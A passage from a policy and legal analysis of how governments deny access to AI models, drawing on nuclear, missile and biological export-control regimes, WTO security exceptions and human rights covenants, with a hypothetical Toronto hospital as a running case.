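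Critics may also ask why governments should prohibit anything before they have clear evidence of danger, when they could wait and act later. Barnett, who is also a co-author of the draft agreement, answers that they may no longer be able to. He describes 15 ways in which governments could lose their ability to restrain AI. He considers five almost impossible to reverse:

- algorithms keep improving until small clusters are enough to train dangerous models;
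- a new kind of AI makes computing limits useless;
- someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model;
- someone releases one;
- someone releases AI models that operate autonomously.

He rates six others as difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and society's growing dependence on AI. He rates four as reversible, including companies' political influence and states' refusal to accept inspections.

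This is a strong argument against waiting, because permission can do permanent damage that a temporary prohibition doesn't. But prohibitions can also be hard to undo. Under the draft agreement, either the United States or China could keep the ceiling in place indefinitely, even if every other party thought AI had become safe.

The argument also supports measures weaker than a prohibition. Barnett recommends policies that would preserve governments' ability to restrain AI with relatively little sacrifice today. A government could accept all of his reasoning and begin by tracking chips, while leaving developers free to train and release models until it had better evidence. But tracking chips does nothing about algorithmic progress, which Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse. The government would be relying on evidence of danger to arrive before training becomes cheap enough to escape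 control.

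## How supplier states use discretion to deny technology

Since the 1970s, governments that supply nuclear, missile and biological technology have agreed on lists of sensitive goods and, for most items, let each government decide whether to allow each sale. This discretion is the legal freedom to grant or deny access within the limits set by law.

Export officials have varying degrees of discretion. An official with a free choice may approve or refuse an export for any lawful reason. Under a presumption of denial, she refuses unless the buyer gives her strong reasons to approve. Under a duty to deny, she must refuse once she has established that the item and the buyer fall under the rule.

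### From free choice to a duty to deny

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a set of understandings among 42 states on exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods, which are civilian goods with military uses. Participants undertake to control everything on the common lists, in practice by requiring an export licence. But under the arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996), the decision to allow or deny a transfer is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". A government could license a sale that all 41 others would refuse and still keep to the arrangement, provided that it made the required reports and did not think the sale destabilising.

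The G7 countries formed the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Members have agreed on a strong presumption against exporting Category I items, which are mainly complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg over 300 km, together with their major parts. The presumption applies whatever the purpose, so it covers civilian space launchers as well as missiles. A supplier may make an exception only rarely. It must first obtain binding undertakings from the recipient's government, and it must take responsibility for ensuring that the buyer uses the item only as stated. Even then, under the guidelines, the decision remains the supplier government's "sole and sovereign judgement".

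The only exports that members rule out entirely are factories for Category I items, because a buyer with a factory can make more rockets without the supplier.

The effect of a presumption of denial also depends on who interprets it. In July 2020 the United States began treating some Category I drones that flew slower than 800 km/h as Category II, where officials decide case by case. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020), written by the assistant secretary of state then in charge, presented this as a responsible way to apply the presumption, after an American effort to reform the controls themselves. MTCR members make decisions by consensus, but the United States could change its own interpretation without the others' consent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, attributes the decision partly to a wish to sell more drones and reports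 criticism that the change weakened the regime.

Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, forbids parties to transfer the items banned by Article I "to any recipient whatsoever". Unlike the Wassenaar and MTCR rules, this prohibition is legally binding, and no assurance from the buyer can lift it. But Article I bans biological agents only where they have no peaceful justification. A government that receives a vaccine laboratory's order for an anthrax culture must therefore judge whether the laboratory is genuine. If it is, Article III doesn't apply and the government may sell or refuse. Article X favours selling, because it commits the parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of biological materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes.

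Suppose a hospital in Toronto wanted to use an American model to look for flaws in its own network. If officials in Washington had full discretion, they could approve the request the same day. Under an MTCR-style presumption, the hospital's good purpose would not be enough, and the Canadian government would have to guarantee that the hospital would use the model only as stated and not pass it on. A duty modelled on Article III would probably not apply, since the same model can find flaws for both attackers and hospitals. To extend the duty to general-purpose models, drafters would have to drop the test of purpose, and the duty would then bar the hospital's use too.

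### Denial notices and undercutting

If a buyer can get the same thing from another supplier, a refusal achieves little and the exporter loses a sale, so suppliers tell each other about their refusals. *Missile Technology FAQs*, published by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, describes the "no undercut" policy shared by the MTCR, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological exports. When the United States refuses a licence on national security or foreign policy grounds, it notifies the other members, who have agreed to consult it before approving the same or a similar export to the same end user. They may still approve the export. The policy doesn't cover refusals of unlisted items, though many governments take those refusals into account.

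Wassenaar participants accepted a weaker commitment. When one government denies an export, the others are not obliged to do the same, and they may approve a sale first and report it afterwards. If a government licenses a transaction in the more sensitive dual-use goods that is essentially identical to one another participant refused in the past three years, it must notify the others within 60 days. The goods may therefore arrive before the government that refused the sale learns that another has approved it.

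When the United States restricted Anthropic in June 2026, the order left OpenAI's competing GPT-5.5 untouched, as Cody (2026) points out in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated company network, and in one of ten attempts it completed a 32-step attack that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. An earlier Mythos model had done so more often. Cody concludes that the order did little for national security, because the same broad capability remained on sale. That goes somewhat too far, since the test didn't include Mythos 5 and a higher success rate matters to an attacker. But a system of notices between governments can't help if the government that refuses one product leaves its closest substitute on the market.

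### Article IV and enrichment

The longest dispute over denial concerns uranium enrichment. About 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and weapons usually need about 90%. The same type of centrifuge can enrich uranium to either level, so a state that can make its own reactor fuel has much of what it needs to make bomb material.

In Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the parties recognise an "inalienable right" to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination and in line with the treaty's bans on spreading and acquiring weapons. They also undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for those purposes. The treaty does not mention enrichment, so readers must work out what its general promise means for that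 sensitive technology, as with the imagined treaty that capped AI training.

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, founded after India's nuclear test of 1974, agreed in the 1970s to restrain exports of enrichment plants. In the 2003 version of the group's guidelines, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency as *INFCIRC/254/Rev.6/Part 1*, they undertook to "exercise restraint" and to encourage buyers to accept supplier involvement or multinational plants as an alternative to national ones, but no list of conditions determined who could buy.

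In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse enrichment technology to every state that did not already have a working plant. Several members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group objected, and the group did not agree on a milder rule until June 2011. Under the new text (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2012), suppliers "should not authorise" a transfer of enrichment or reprocessing technology unless the recipient meets a minimum set of criteria. The recipient must belong to the NPT and comply fully with it. The IAEA's secretariat must not have reported it to the agency's board for a serious safeguards breach that the board is still considering. The recipient must also apply effective export controls, give the supplier guarantees against explosive use and resale, and meet standards for security and safety.

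The recipient must also accept an additional protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access, or, until it does, a recognised regional system. Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other's facilities, wanted that alternative. Suppliers should sell enrichment plants as closed units, so that the buyer can run them without learning how to copy them. A state that meets every criterion is still not entitled to a plant, because suppliers have reserved the right to add conditions as a matter of national policy.

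### Does Article IV forbid this?

Critics, including Iran and many non-aligned states, make a serious legal argument that the right to produce nuclear energy must cover enrichment, because producing fuel is part of producing energy. They also argue that the promise of "the fullest possible exchange" would mean little if suppliers could exclude the technology that makes a country independent of them. Under Article III of the NPT, the parties agreed to use inspections to keep nuclear programmes peaceful, and agreed that inspections should not hamper development. In the critics' view, a state that accepts inspections has therefore met the treaty's conditions, but the suppliers added more in a forum where most buyers have no vote.

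The charge of discrimination also has some force. In 2008 the group exempted India from its rule that buyers must accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. India had never joined the NPT, so states that had joined could complain of unequal treatment. In 2011 the new criteria excluded India from enrichment technology because it was not an NPT party, and the Indian government protested that the group was taking back part of what it had granted.

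Suppliers reply that Article IV protects what a state may do for itself but doesn't oblige anyone to supply the means. It begins by providing that nothing in the treaty shall affect the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Suppliers accept that they have a duty to facilitate exchange, but argue that it is general enough to be met with reactors, fuel, training or medical isotopes. They also argue that the "possible" exchange it refers to includes only what can be done without helping others to build weapons. *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, by the British treaty-verification organisation VERTIC, comes close to this answer when it describes the guidelines as a way to implement the duty to cooperate consistently with non-proliferation norms.

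The suppliers have the stronger argument about enrichment plants, though not about everything. A supplier that refused all nuclear cooperation to a state with a clean inspection record, merely to protect its own reactor industry, could hardly claim to be facilitating exchange. So Article IV limits suppliers' discretion, but falls well short of requiring them to sell centrifuges. An AI treaty that promised "the fullest possible exchange" of AI for peaceful purposes would probably likewise rule out total refusal without a good reason, but would not entitle a state to a particular model unless the text named it.

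Practice hasn't settled the legal question. Suppliers have restricted exports of enrichment technology for decades without a court finding them in breach, but other parties have protested for just as long, so there is no shared practice from which to infer agreement on what the treaty requires. In 2010 all the parties present at an NPT review conference agreed that states should respect each other's fuel-cycle choices. Both sides could accept that wording, since a supplier can respect another state's decision to build an enrichment plant and still refuse to sell it the plant.

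Russia supplied centrifuge plants to China, and the European company Urenco's technology went into plants in the United States and France. All three buyers already had nuclear weapons and their own enrichment technology. States without enrichment technology mostly developed it themselves or obtained it covertly. Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, and his network later supplied Iran and Libya. Denial did not keep the knowledge secret, but the engineering still took Iran 19 years, from acquiring its first designs in 1987 to announcing in 2006 that it had enriched uranium.

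### What excluded states receive

Suppliers that deny a state enrichment technology can offer it enriched uranium instead. The IAEA owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium, filled in 2019, at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The reserve holds up to 90 tonnes, enough for one full core of a typical large reactor. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the United States, the European Union, Norway, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan paid about $150 million for it.

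A state may buy from this fuel bank if a supply disruption that is neither technical nor commercial has left it without fuel and it cannot find another seller. Its peaceful nuclear activities must also be under IAEA inspection, with no unresolved problems with the inspectors. It pays the market price. As developing countries insisted, it does not have to give up enrichment. The bank therefore insures against a politically motivated cut-off of fuel but does not settle the argument over Article IV.

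The United Arab Emirates made a different bargain in its 2009 agreement with the United States, giving up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory in return for American nuclear cooperation. It also obtained the right to seek new terms if the United States offered a neighbour a better deal. State B, which promised not to train large models and got no access to its partner's models, could have asked for similar terms.

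In AI, the closest equivalent to nuclear fuel is the answers a hosted model returns, and the closest equivalent to an enrichment plant is the weights, or the chips to train new ones. China's draft controls follow the nuclear pattern by restricting weights but not use over the internet, while Lutnick's letter cut off both. A fuel bank is harder to imagine for AI because weights, unlike reactor fuel, are not used up. An international body could keep a copy of a model and run it for customers whose access a government had cut off for political reasons. The developer's government would have to trust that body never to lose the copy or serve users the government had good grounds to exclude.

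In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes using access to advanced chips to reward states that regulate frontier AI. An International AI Agency would monitor whether each state regulates frontier developers adequately, and would also promote research and shared benefits. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, states without a regime certified by the agency would not be allowed to import advanced chips. The parties would start with a registry that gives each chip a unique identity, add random audits, and later add features built into the chips.

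This improves on control by nationality because an excluded state could take steps to qualify. An outside agency would judge whether it had done so, whereas nuclear suppliers apply their criteria themselves. Belfield also notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that the nuclear suppliers control, so a state refused by one seller would have fewer others to turn to. But he presents certification as a condition for importing chips. Unless the parties also promised to supply certified states, a state could be certified and still find no seller. The plan also assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing. Belfield accepts that it would be much less compelling if algorithms improved sharply or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

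Other proposals try to secure access to the models themselves. *Cut Off*, which Leicht wrote before the June letter, suggests that American allies offer cheap energy for data centres in return for a contractual guarantee of frontier access. If the company broke the contract, the host could switch off the power and leave it with an expensive data centre it could not use. Such a contract would not have overridden Lutnick's letter, and no company would choose criminal penalties at home over a lawsuit abroad. Leicht instead expects technology companies with money at stake overseas to lobby Washington against a cut-off. On 12 June they would have had only 90 minutes to do so, but lobbying might have shortened the 18-day cut-off that followed.

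*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states without frontier developers build a model together, with guaranteed access for every member. It describes the alternatives as dependency for states that adopt American or Chinese systems and weakness for states that do without them. It counts 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, other countries. The obstacle is hardware. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 H100 chips, about a fourteenth of the 1,079,000 in the United States. The blueprint projects that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the cluster to run it on will cost $20.6 billion. Members could share those costs, but building the cluster would take years, so the proposal offers little to a hospital that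 loses access next month.

### The complaint about dependency

Before June 2026, the danger of a cut-off was discussed mostly in policy papers. That month, President Emmanuel Macron raised it at a G7 lunch attended by Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, he warned that if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off ...", it would harm both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies themselves. His warning was about how customers would react, not about a broken treaty. Customers pay less for a service that may vanish, and they look for a second supplier.

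A columnist for India's Mint took the restrictions as a sign that Washington now treated models as strategic assets, as it had treated chips four years earlier. The columnist found it paradoxical that the restrictions covered foreign researchers at American laboratories, because the United States had built its lead partly on talent from abroad. The former official Chris McGuire recalled in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally exempted foreign nationals inside the country from its controls on emerging technology, because of the effect on American business.

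Neither government turned away from Washington over these objections, and India signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. But Macron and the Indian columnist saw no reason to expect that access would last, and neither that declaration nor any other agreement has given them one.

Leicht, who shares the fear of exclusion, also makes the best security case for selective denial. If a new model can find flaws in software, the developer should give it first to those who can fix them, then to customers it has vetted, and later to everyone else. According to Cody, Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing had used a Mythos model to identify more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software before the June shutdown. Criminals could have found the same vulnerabilities if they had been given access at the same time.

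The risk of theft is another reason to restrict access. Model weights in a poorly guarded foreign data centre are a target, and many governments have not begun to think about protecting them. Subscribers can also copy some of a model's capabilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Leicht cites reports that developers six to nine months behind the frontier owe part of their success to distillation. Checking customers' identities may therefore slow a developer's competitors as well as criminals.

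He expects officials to act on other reasons as well. An intelligence agency that knows of secret software flaws might want to learn which ones a new model is about to expose, and delay the release while it uses them. A government in a trade dispute might use access to models as leverage. When officials have full discretion, they don't have to explain a refusal, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was made for security or for one of these other reasons. Published criteria like those of 2011 would at least let a refused state check whether it had met them.

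### How long denial lasts for AI

AI suppliers can cut off buyers much faster than nuclear suppliers can. A reactor usually runs for one to two years between refuellings, so a buyer whose supplier stops deliveries has time to look for another. Customers of a hosted model lose access as soon as the developer closes their accounts. Sudden denial, which Macron complained about, is therefore easier in AI than in nearly any earlier technology.

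Lasting denial is harder for AI models than for centrifuges. Centrifuge designs saved Iran some work, but it still needed years of engineering, whereas anyone with a copy of a model's weights and suitable hardware can run the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, notes that users can also bypass the model's safeguards by further training or cleverly worded requests.

How long a denial can last then depends mainly on how soon someone publishes a comparable model. Estimates of this delay differ because they measure different things. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models were about four months behind closed ones. The National Law Review reports two findings by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models itself.

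| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025 | Open models and closed frontier models | 3 months in certain capabilities, more than 6 months in general |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open models and closed frontier models | About 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and a comparable American model | About 6 months |

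The lag for a single skill can be shorter than these averages. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which within a day replaced Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for front-end coding, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Fable 5 had come out on 9 June, 37 days before Kimi K3. Moonshot promised to publish the full weights by 27 July. However, building web pages is very different from breaking into networks, so this result is not evidence of a five-week lag in cyberattacks.

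A four-month delay can still be useful. In a hypothetical case where defenders with a new model halve the number of unrepaired flaws every two months, a quarter of the flaws remain after four months and a sixteenth after eight. If attackers had got the model after 18 days, the length of the American restriction, about four-fifths would have remained. Even this overstates what the June order achieved, because the order also took the model from defenders, who repaired nothing with it in the meantime. Denial helps when the supplier uses the delay, which requires gating that gives defenders access.

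Denial is much less likely to preserve a national lead. A Lawfare article calls it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by keeping its best models from rivals. Refused customers can turn to Chinese models, which in mid-2026 already accounted for about 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. A contributor to Just Security expects a similar shift to Chinese models if the US government shuts down American open-weight development, since most governments and universities will never be able to build frontier models and will adapt whatever open ones exist.

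Export controls have a poor record of containing published information. In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a munition and investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann over the spread of his email software, but by 1996 it had moved most commercial encryption to milder controls. In 2013 the Wassenaar states added intrusion software to their lists. The definitions also covered legitimate security testing, and the Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule after researchers and industry protested. Cody takes both episodes as evidence that controls on code fail. The second is weaker evidence because the 2013 controls were badly defined, and a better definition might have worked.

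*The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the January 2025 US rule controlled certain closed weights but exempted published ones. The exemption was awkward because a developer needed a licence to send controlled weights abroad but not to publish them for the whole world. However, requiring a licence for files already on thousands of computers would mainly burden people who obey the rule.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Hardware is one candidate. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to four bits each, a common format. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need at least 18 of them to hold the model, at a cost of a little over half a million dollars at 2025 prices. That is enough to stop a lone amateur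 from running it at home, but not a state or a well-funded criminal group, and smaller users can rent a hosted copy.

The other chokepoint is before publication, and for many of the strongest open models that means in China. Beijing has promised to approve open releases automatically under its draft controls. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a sign that Beijing could stop open releases but isn't doing so now. If it did, anyone relying on open weights would probably fall further behind American models, and an American refusal to provide access would keep comparable capabilities from them for longer.

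The United States and China have no forum in which to agree on this. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but not to the MTCR or the Wassenaar Arrangement. Wassenaar participants could add model weights to their control lists only by consensus, so Russia could block the change. Frustration with the arrangement had led American and European officials to discuss a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). Such a group could coordinate refusals among allies, but a notice from Washington would not oblige Beijing even to consult before a Chinese developer published an equivalent model.

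## Other international law that forbids or requires withholding

A government that refuses to export an AI model probably belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and has probably ratified at least one of the two main human rights covenants. It must also carry out binding decisions of the UN Security Council. An AI agreement that doesn't mention access leaves these duties in place. A Toronto hospital that lost access to an American model could therefore look to trade law or human rights law for help. The government that cut it off could argue that the law on cross-border harm, weapons or computer crime required it to refuse.

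### Goods, services and a file that could be either

The WTO has separate rules for goods, in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and for services, in the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Only the GATT contains a general ban on export restrictions, so the hospital's case depends heavily on which agreement covers a model.

Remote use looks like a service, much as if the hospital had phoned an American engineer for advice. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, rejects classifying generative AI generally as goods and analyses it as a service. Soprana likewise concludes that an AI policy falls under the GATS to the extent that it affects trade in services.

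Weights are harder to classify. A developer that ships them on a portable drive sends a product through customs, but if it sends the same file over the internet, customs officers have nothing to inspect. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) explains that WTO members have discussed such electronic transmissions since 1998 without deciding whether they are goods or services. Most of the argument has been about a moratorium on customs duties on them, which lapsed in March 2026 because members could not agree on how long to extend it.

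Some developing countries read the moratorium as covering only the signal, which left them free to tax the software it carried. Others, including the United States, thought it covered the content too. Supporters of the broad reading doubt that anyone can usefully sort digital transmissions into goods and services. The EU has long held that a transmission can be a service, to which customs duties do not apply. Indonesia went furthest in the other direction when it created a tariff heading in 2018 for software and other digital goods sent electronically. It set the duty at zero, however, and has since promised the United States that it would abolish the heading.

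The end of the moratorium does not help the hospital, because the moratorium concerned duties on imports and the hospital's problem is a restriction on exports. But the same arguments apply to weights. The GATT almost certainly applies to weights on a drive, but whether it applies to weights sent online is open. One argument that it does is that weights are a fixed file and the buyer keeps a copy. It would also be odd if a state could avoid the GATT just by requiring exporters to send weights online. On the other side, customs rules on value and origin assume that an object arrives at a border. In 2009 the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from its panels, also held that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings, made under the services agreement, covered electronic distribution.

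### The GATT's ban on export restrictions

Article XI of the GATT forbids members to prohibit or restrict exports of any product to another member, except through duties, taxes or other charges. This expressly includes restrictions through export licences. In 1999 a panel ruled that India's import licensing was a restriction because officials had discretion to refuse. An earlier panel had objected to Japanese export licences for semiconductors, which took up to three months to issue.

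Lutnick's June 2026 letter required a licence that his department could refuse. If weights are a product, the letter restricted exports on its face to the extent that it covered weights. The Chinese draft's ordinary licences for core technology would have the same problem. Its automatic licences for open releases would probably be lawful, because a licence that officials must grant does not limit exports.

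The United States can counter that the drafters may have used "export licences" to mean licences that divide up a quota, not security licences. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) examines this argument in detail. When the United States, the EU and Japan challenged China's restrictions on rare earths, they used Article XI against its quotas but not against its conditions on which companies could export. The WTO's guide to its own practice supports the opposite reading. Members must notify all quantitative restrictions and cite a WTO provision that justifies each, and the guide's examples include restrictions on weapons and nuclear material. If Article XI did not cover security controls, members would not need to justify them. No panel has decided the question, and Jaffe considers it a close call.

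Article I of the GATT also forbids discriminating between members in export formalities. The letter treated every foreign country alike, so it was less open to this objection than a rule aimed at China would have been. If the United States exempted its partners in the San Francisco Declaration from future restrictions, every other WTO member would have an argument under Article I.

### Foreign suppliers, but not foreign customers

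The GATS applies to measures that affect trade in services, including services sent from one member's territory into another's. An order that stops Anthropic from serving Toronto affects such trade. However, the main GATS duties protect the services and service suppliers of other members. The United States must treat Canadian suppliers no worse than British ones and, in sectors it has opened, must let them compete with American companies on equal terms. These duties are hard for the hospital to rely on because it is a customer and Anthropic is an American supplier. The GATS has no general rule against stopping a state's own companies from exporting services.

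A Canadian company that builds its product on the model might have a stronger claim. Suppose it sells legal software to law firms in New York, and the US government cuts off its access to the model while its American competitors keep theirs. This would put it at a disadvantage as a foreign supplier in the American market, and Canada could bring a claim on its behalf if the United States had opened that sector to foreign suppliers. The claim would have failed on 12 June because the American competitors lost the model too, but a nationality gate that cut off only foreign users would be easier to challenge.

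Article VI of the GATS requires members to administer general measures affecting trade in services reasonably, objectively and impartially in sectors where they have made commitments. This duty doesn't mention foreign suppliers, so it might cover how officials handle export licences. But it regulates how a state applies a restriction, not whether the state may have one. An order addressed to a single company may not count as a general measure.

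### Who judges a threat to national security

A state that has broken one of these trade rules may have an excuse. The GATT and the GATS both allow a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints both clauses, which differ slightly. The GATT exception covers nuclear materials, traffic in arms or in other goods that supply a military establishment, and "war or other emergency in international relations". The GATS has no arms clause. It refers to services that supply a military establishment, and it requires members to inform the WTO's services council of their security measures as fully as possible.

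A self-judging clause lets the state invoking it decide whether its conditions are met. The words "which it considers" make at least part of the GATT's security exception self-judging, and for decades governments avoided settling how much. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained about American export licences that favoured other countries. The GATT's members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1, relying on the security exception without deciding whether the licences broke any other rule.

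The first ruling on the exception came in 2019. In 2016 Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods in transit to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and later that year it barred some of them altogether. As the panel report published by the WTO (2019) records, Russia asked the panel merely to note that it had invoked the exception. The panel refused, but then ruled in Russia's favour. *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a commentary from the day of publication, quotes the main passages, which set out this test:

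- **The circumstances.** The panel decides for itself whether a war or emergency exists. An emergency can be an armed conflict, open or latent, but also heightened tension or crisis, or general instability engulfing or surrounding a state.
- **The interest.** The state chooses its essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and can't relabel an ordinary trade interest. The further the situation is from war, the more precisely it must explain the interest.
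- **The connection.** The measure must meet "a minimum requirement of plausibility" as protection for that interest.

Later panels largely followed this approach, with worse results for the states that invoked the exception.

| Year | Measure | Did the exception apply? | What became of the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Russian limits on Ukrainian transit | Yes | WTO members adopted it |
| 2020 | Saudi treatment of a Qatari broadcaster whose programmes a Saudi company pirated | Yes for making it hard to enforce its rights through Saudi lawyers; no for refusing to prosecute the pirates | Saudi Arabia appealed, and the two states later ended the dispute |
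| 2022 | American tariffs on steel and aluminium | No, because there was no emergency | The United States appealed |
| 2022 | American rule that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China" | No, because there was no emergency | The United States appealed |

Since December 2019 the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear a case, because the United States has blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can therefore keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it, as the United States did with both rulings of 2022.

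If a panel applied the test to Lutnick's letter, it would readily accept that keeping powerful models from foreign military intelligence is an essential security interest. The letter's connection to that interest is also plausible, even for Toronto, since an intelligence agency could use a front company in Canada, but it is weaker for a British engineer whom Anthropic already employed in San Francisco. The emergency requirement would be the hardest to meet, because the panel in the Hong Kong case looked for a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations, and in May 2026 the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to hold talks on AI.

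Jaffe suggests that the United States would do better in the chip dispute to rely on the clause about supplying a military establishment. He draws on Kentaro Ikeda, who would consider how likely the item is to reach a military, how sensitive it is and whether military tension exists. The argument could also work for a hosted model. A Chinese intelligence agency's subscription would be a service to a military establishment, unlike the hospital's. No panel has tested the clause, but one might accept a ban on both if there was a real risk that the agency would pose as a hospital.

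The United States rejects panel review of security claims. Its *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (March 2026) proposes that members adopt a binding interpretation under which each state decides for itself whether its action is necessary and whether a listed circumstance exists. A panel would only note that the state had invoked the exception. The United States argues that judgements about security are political, and that no government would withdraw a measure it considers vital because a trade panel told it to. The 2022 rulings support the claim about withdrawal.

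The 2019 panel has the better textual argument. If the invoking state decided everything, the list of circumstances would serve no purpose, and any government could escape any trade rule by citing security. The American proposal would also need the support of three quarters of the members.

Some trade agreements come closer to the American position. The security exception in the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada covers measures that a party considers necessary to protect its own essential security interests, without limiting them to listed circumstances. Canada would therefore have even fewer arguments under that agreement than at the WTO.

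The Biden administration's earlier proposal, from December 2024, would let a state harmed by a security measure bring a "non-violation" claim, which seeks compensation for lost benefits without alleging a breach. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) notes this difference between the two proposals and asks whether the Trump administration still accepts the idea. If it does, Canada might get permission to withdraw some trade concessions of equal value, but the hospital would not get the model back in either case.

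### China's complaint over chips

In December 2022 China opened a WTO dispute, DS615, over American controls on advanced chips. China alleges that the controls restrict exports in breach of Article XI, discriminate against it in breach of Article I, and break rules on investment, patents and the publication of regulations. Its only claim under the GATS concerns Article VI. The United States agreed to talks but said that WTO dispute settlement cannot review or resolve issues of national security.

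China expanded the complaint several times, most recently in January 2025, but by the spring of 2026 the case had not gone to a panel. The US Trade Representative's page on the case, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists it as pending. China also retaliated directly in December 2024 by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It has since eased the ban.

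Winning would be of limited use to China. The United States could block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members, and a ruling against discretionary export licences would also put China's own draft catalogue at legal risk. The case is about chips and related technology, so a panel could decide every claim without settling whether an AI model is a good or a service.

### Two covenants, each binding one of the two powers

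Trade law gives rights only to governments, but human rights law may give an excluded user rights of her own. The two main treaties are the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The United States and China have signed both, but the United States has ratified only the first and China only the second. An American refusal of access therefore has to comply with the right to information in the civil rights covenant, and a Chinese one with the right to science in the economic and social rights covenant.

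Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, "regardless of frontiers". A model's answer to a question about network security is information in the ordinary sense. But the article mainly protects people from governments that interfere with communication between a willing source and a willing recipient. It doesn't oblige a company to supply anyone, so a user whom Anthropic excluded on its own initiative would have no claim under it. The article also fits poorly when a model acts by itself. An AI agent that breaks into a network is not, or not only, giving its user information.

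Territory is a further obstacle, because each party owes its duties to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States reads this as requiring a person to meet both conditions. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, also includes people abroad who are within a state's power or effective control. A nurse in Toronto whose account stops working would probably have no claim under either reading, since closing an account is not control over a person. A Canadian engineer who lives in San Francisco has a much better claim, as does an American customer who lost the model along with everybody else.

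A state may restrict the right by law where necessary for certain purposes, including national security. The Human Rights Committee interpreted these conditions strictly in a 2011 general comment. The law must be precise and must not give officials unfettered discretion. The government must show a specific threat with a direct and immediate connection to the expression it restricts, and must choose the least intrusive means that would work.

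Lutnick's letter would be hard to justify under several of these conditions. Its legal basis was doubtful, members of Congress had to ask for the evidence, and the Annex A list two weeks later showed that a narrower measure was possible. The government could argue that it needed time to find out what was safe and that an 18-day restriction was proportionate. The engineer would have the stronger argument but nowhere to bring a complaint. The United States does not accept individual complaints to the Committee, and when it ratified the covenant it declared that American courts could not apply these articles directly.

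Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. The committee that monitors the covenant said in 2020 that states should remove rules that unjustifiably limit access to scientific goods, services and information, and should ensure access to applications critical to health. A patient in Nairobi whose clinic relies on a Chinese open-weight model for diagnosis could base an argument on this if Beijing stopped new releases.

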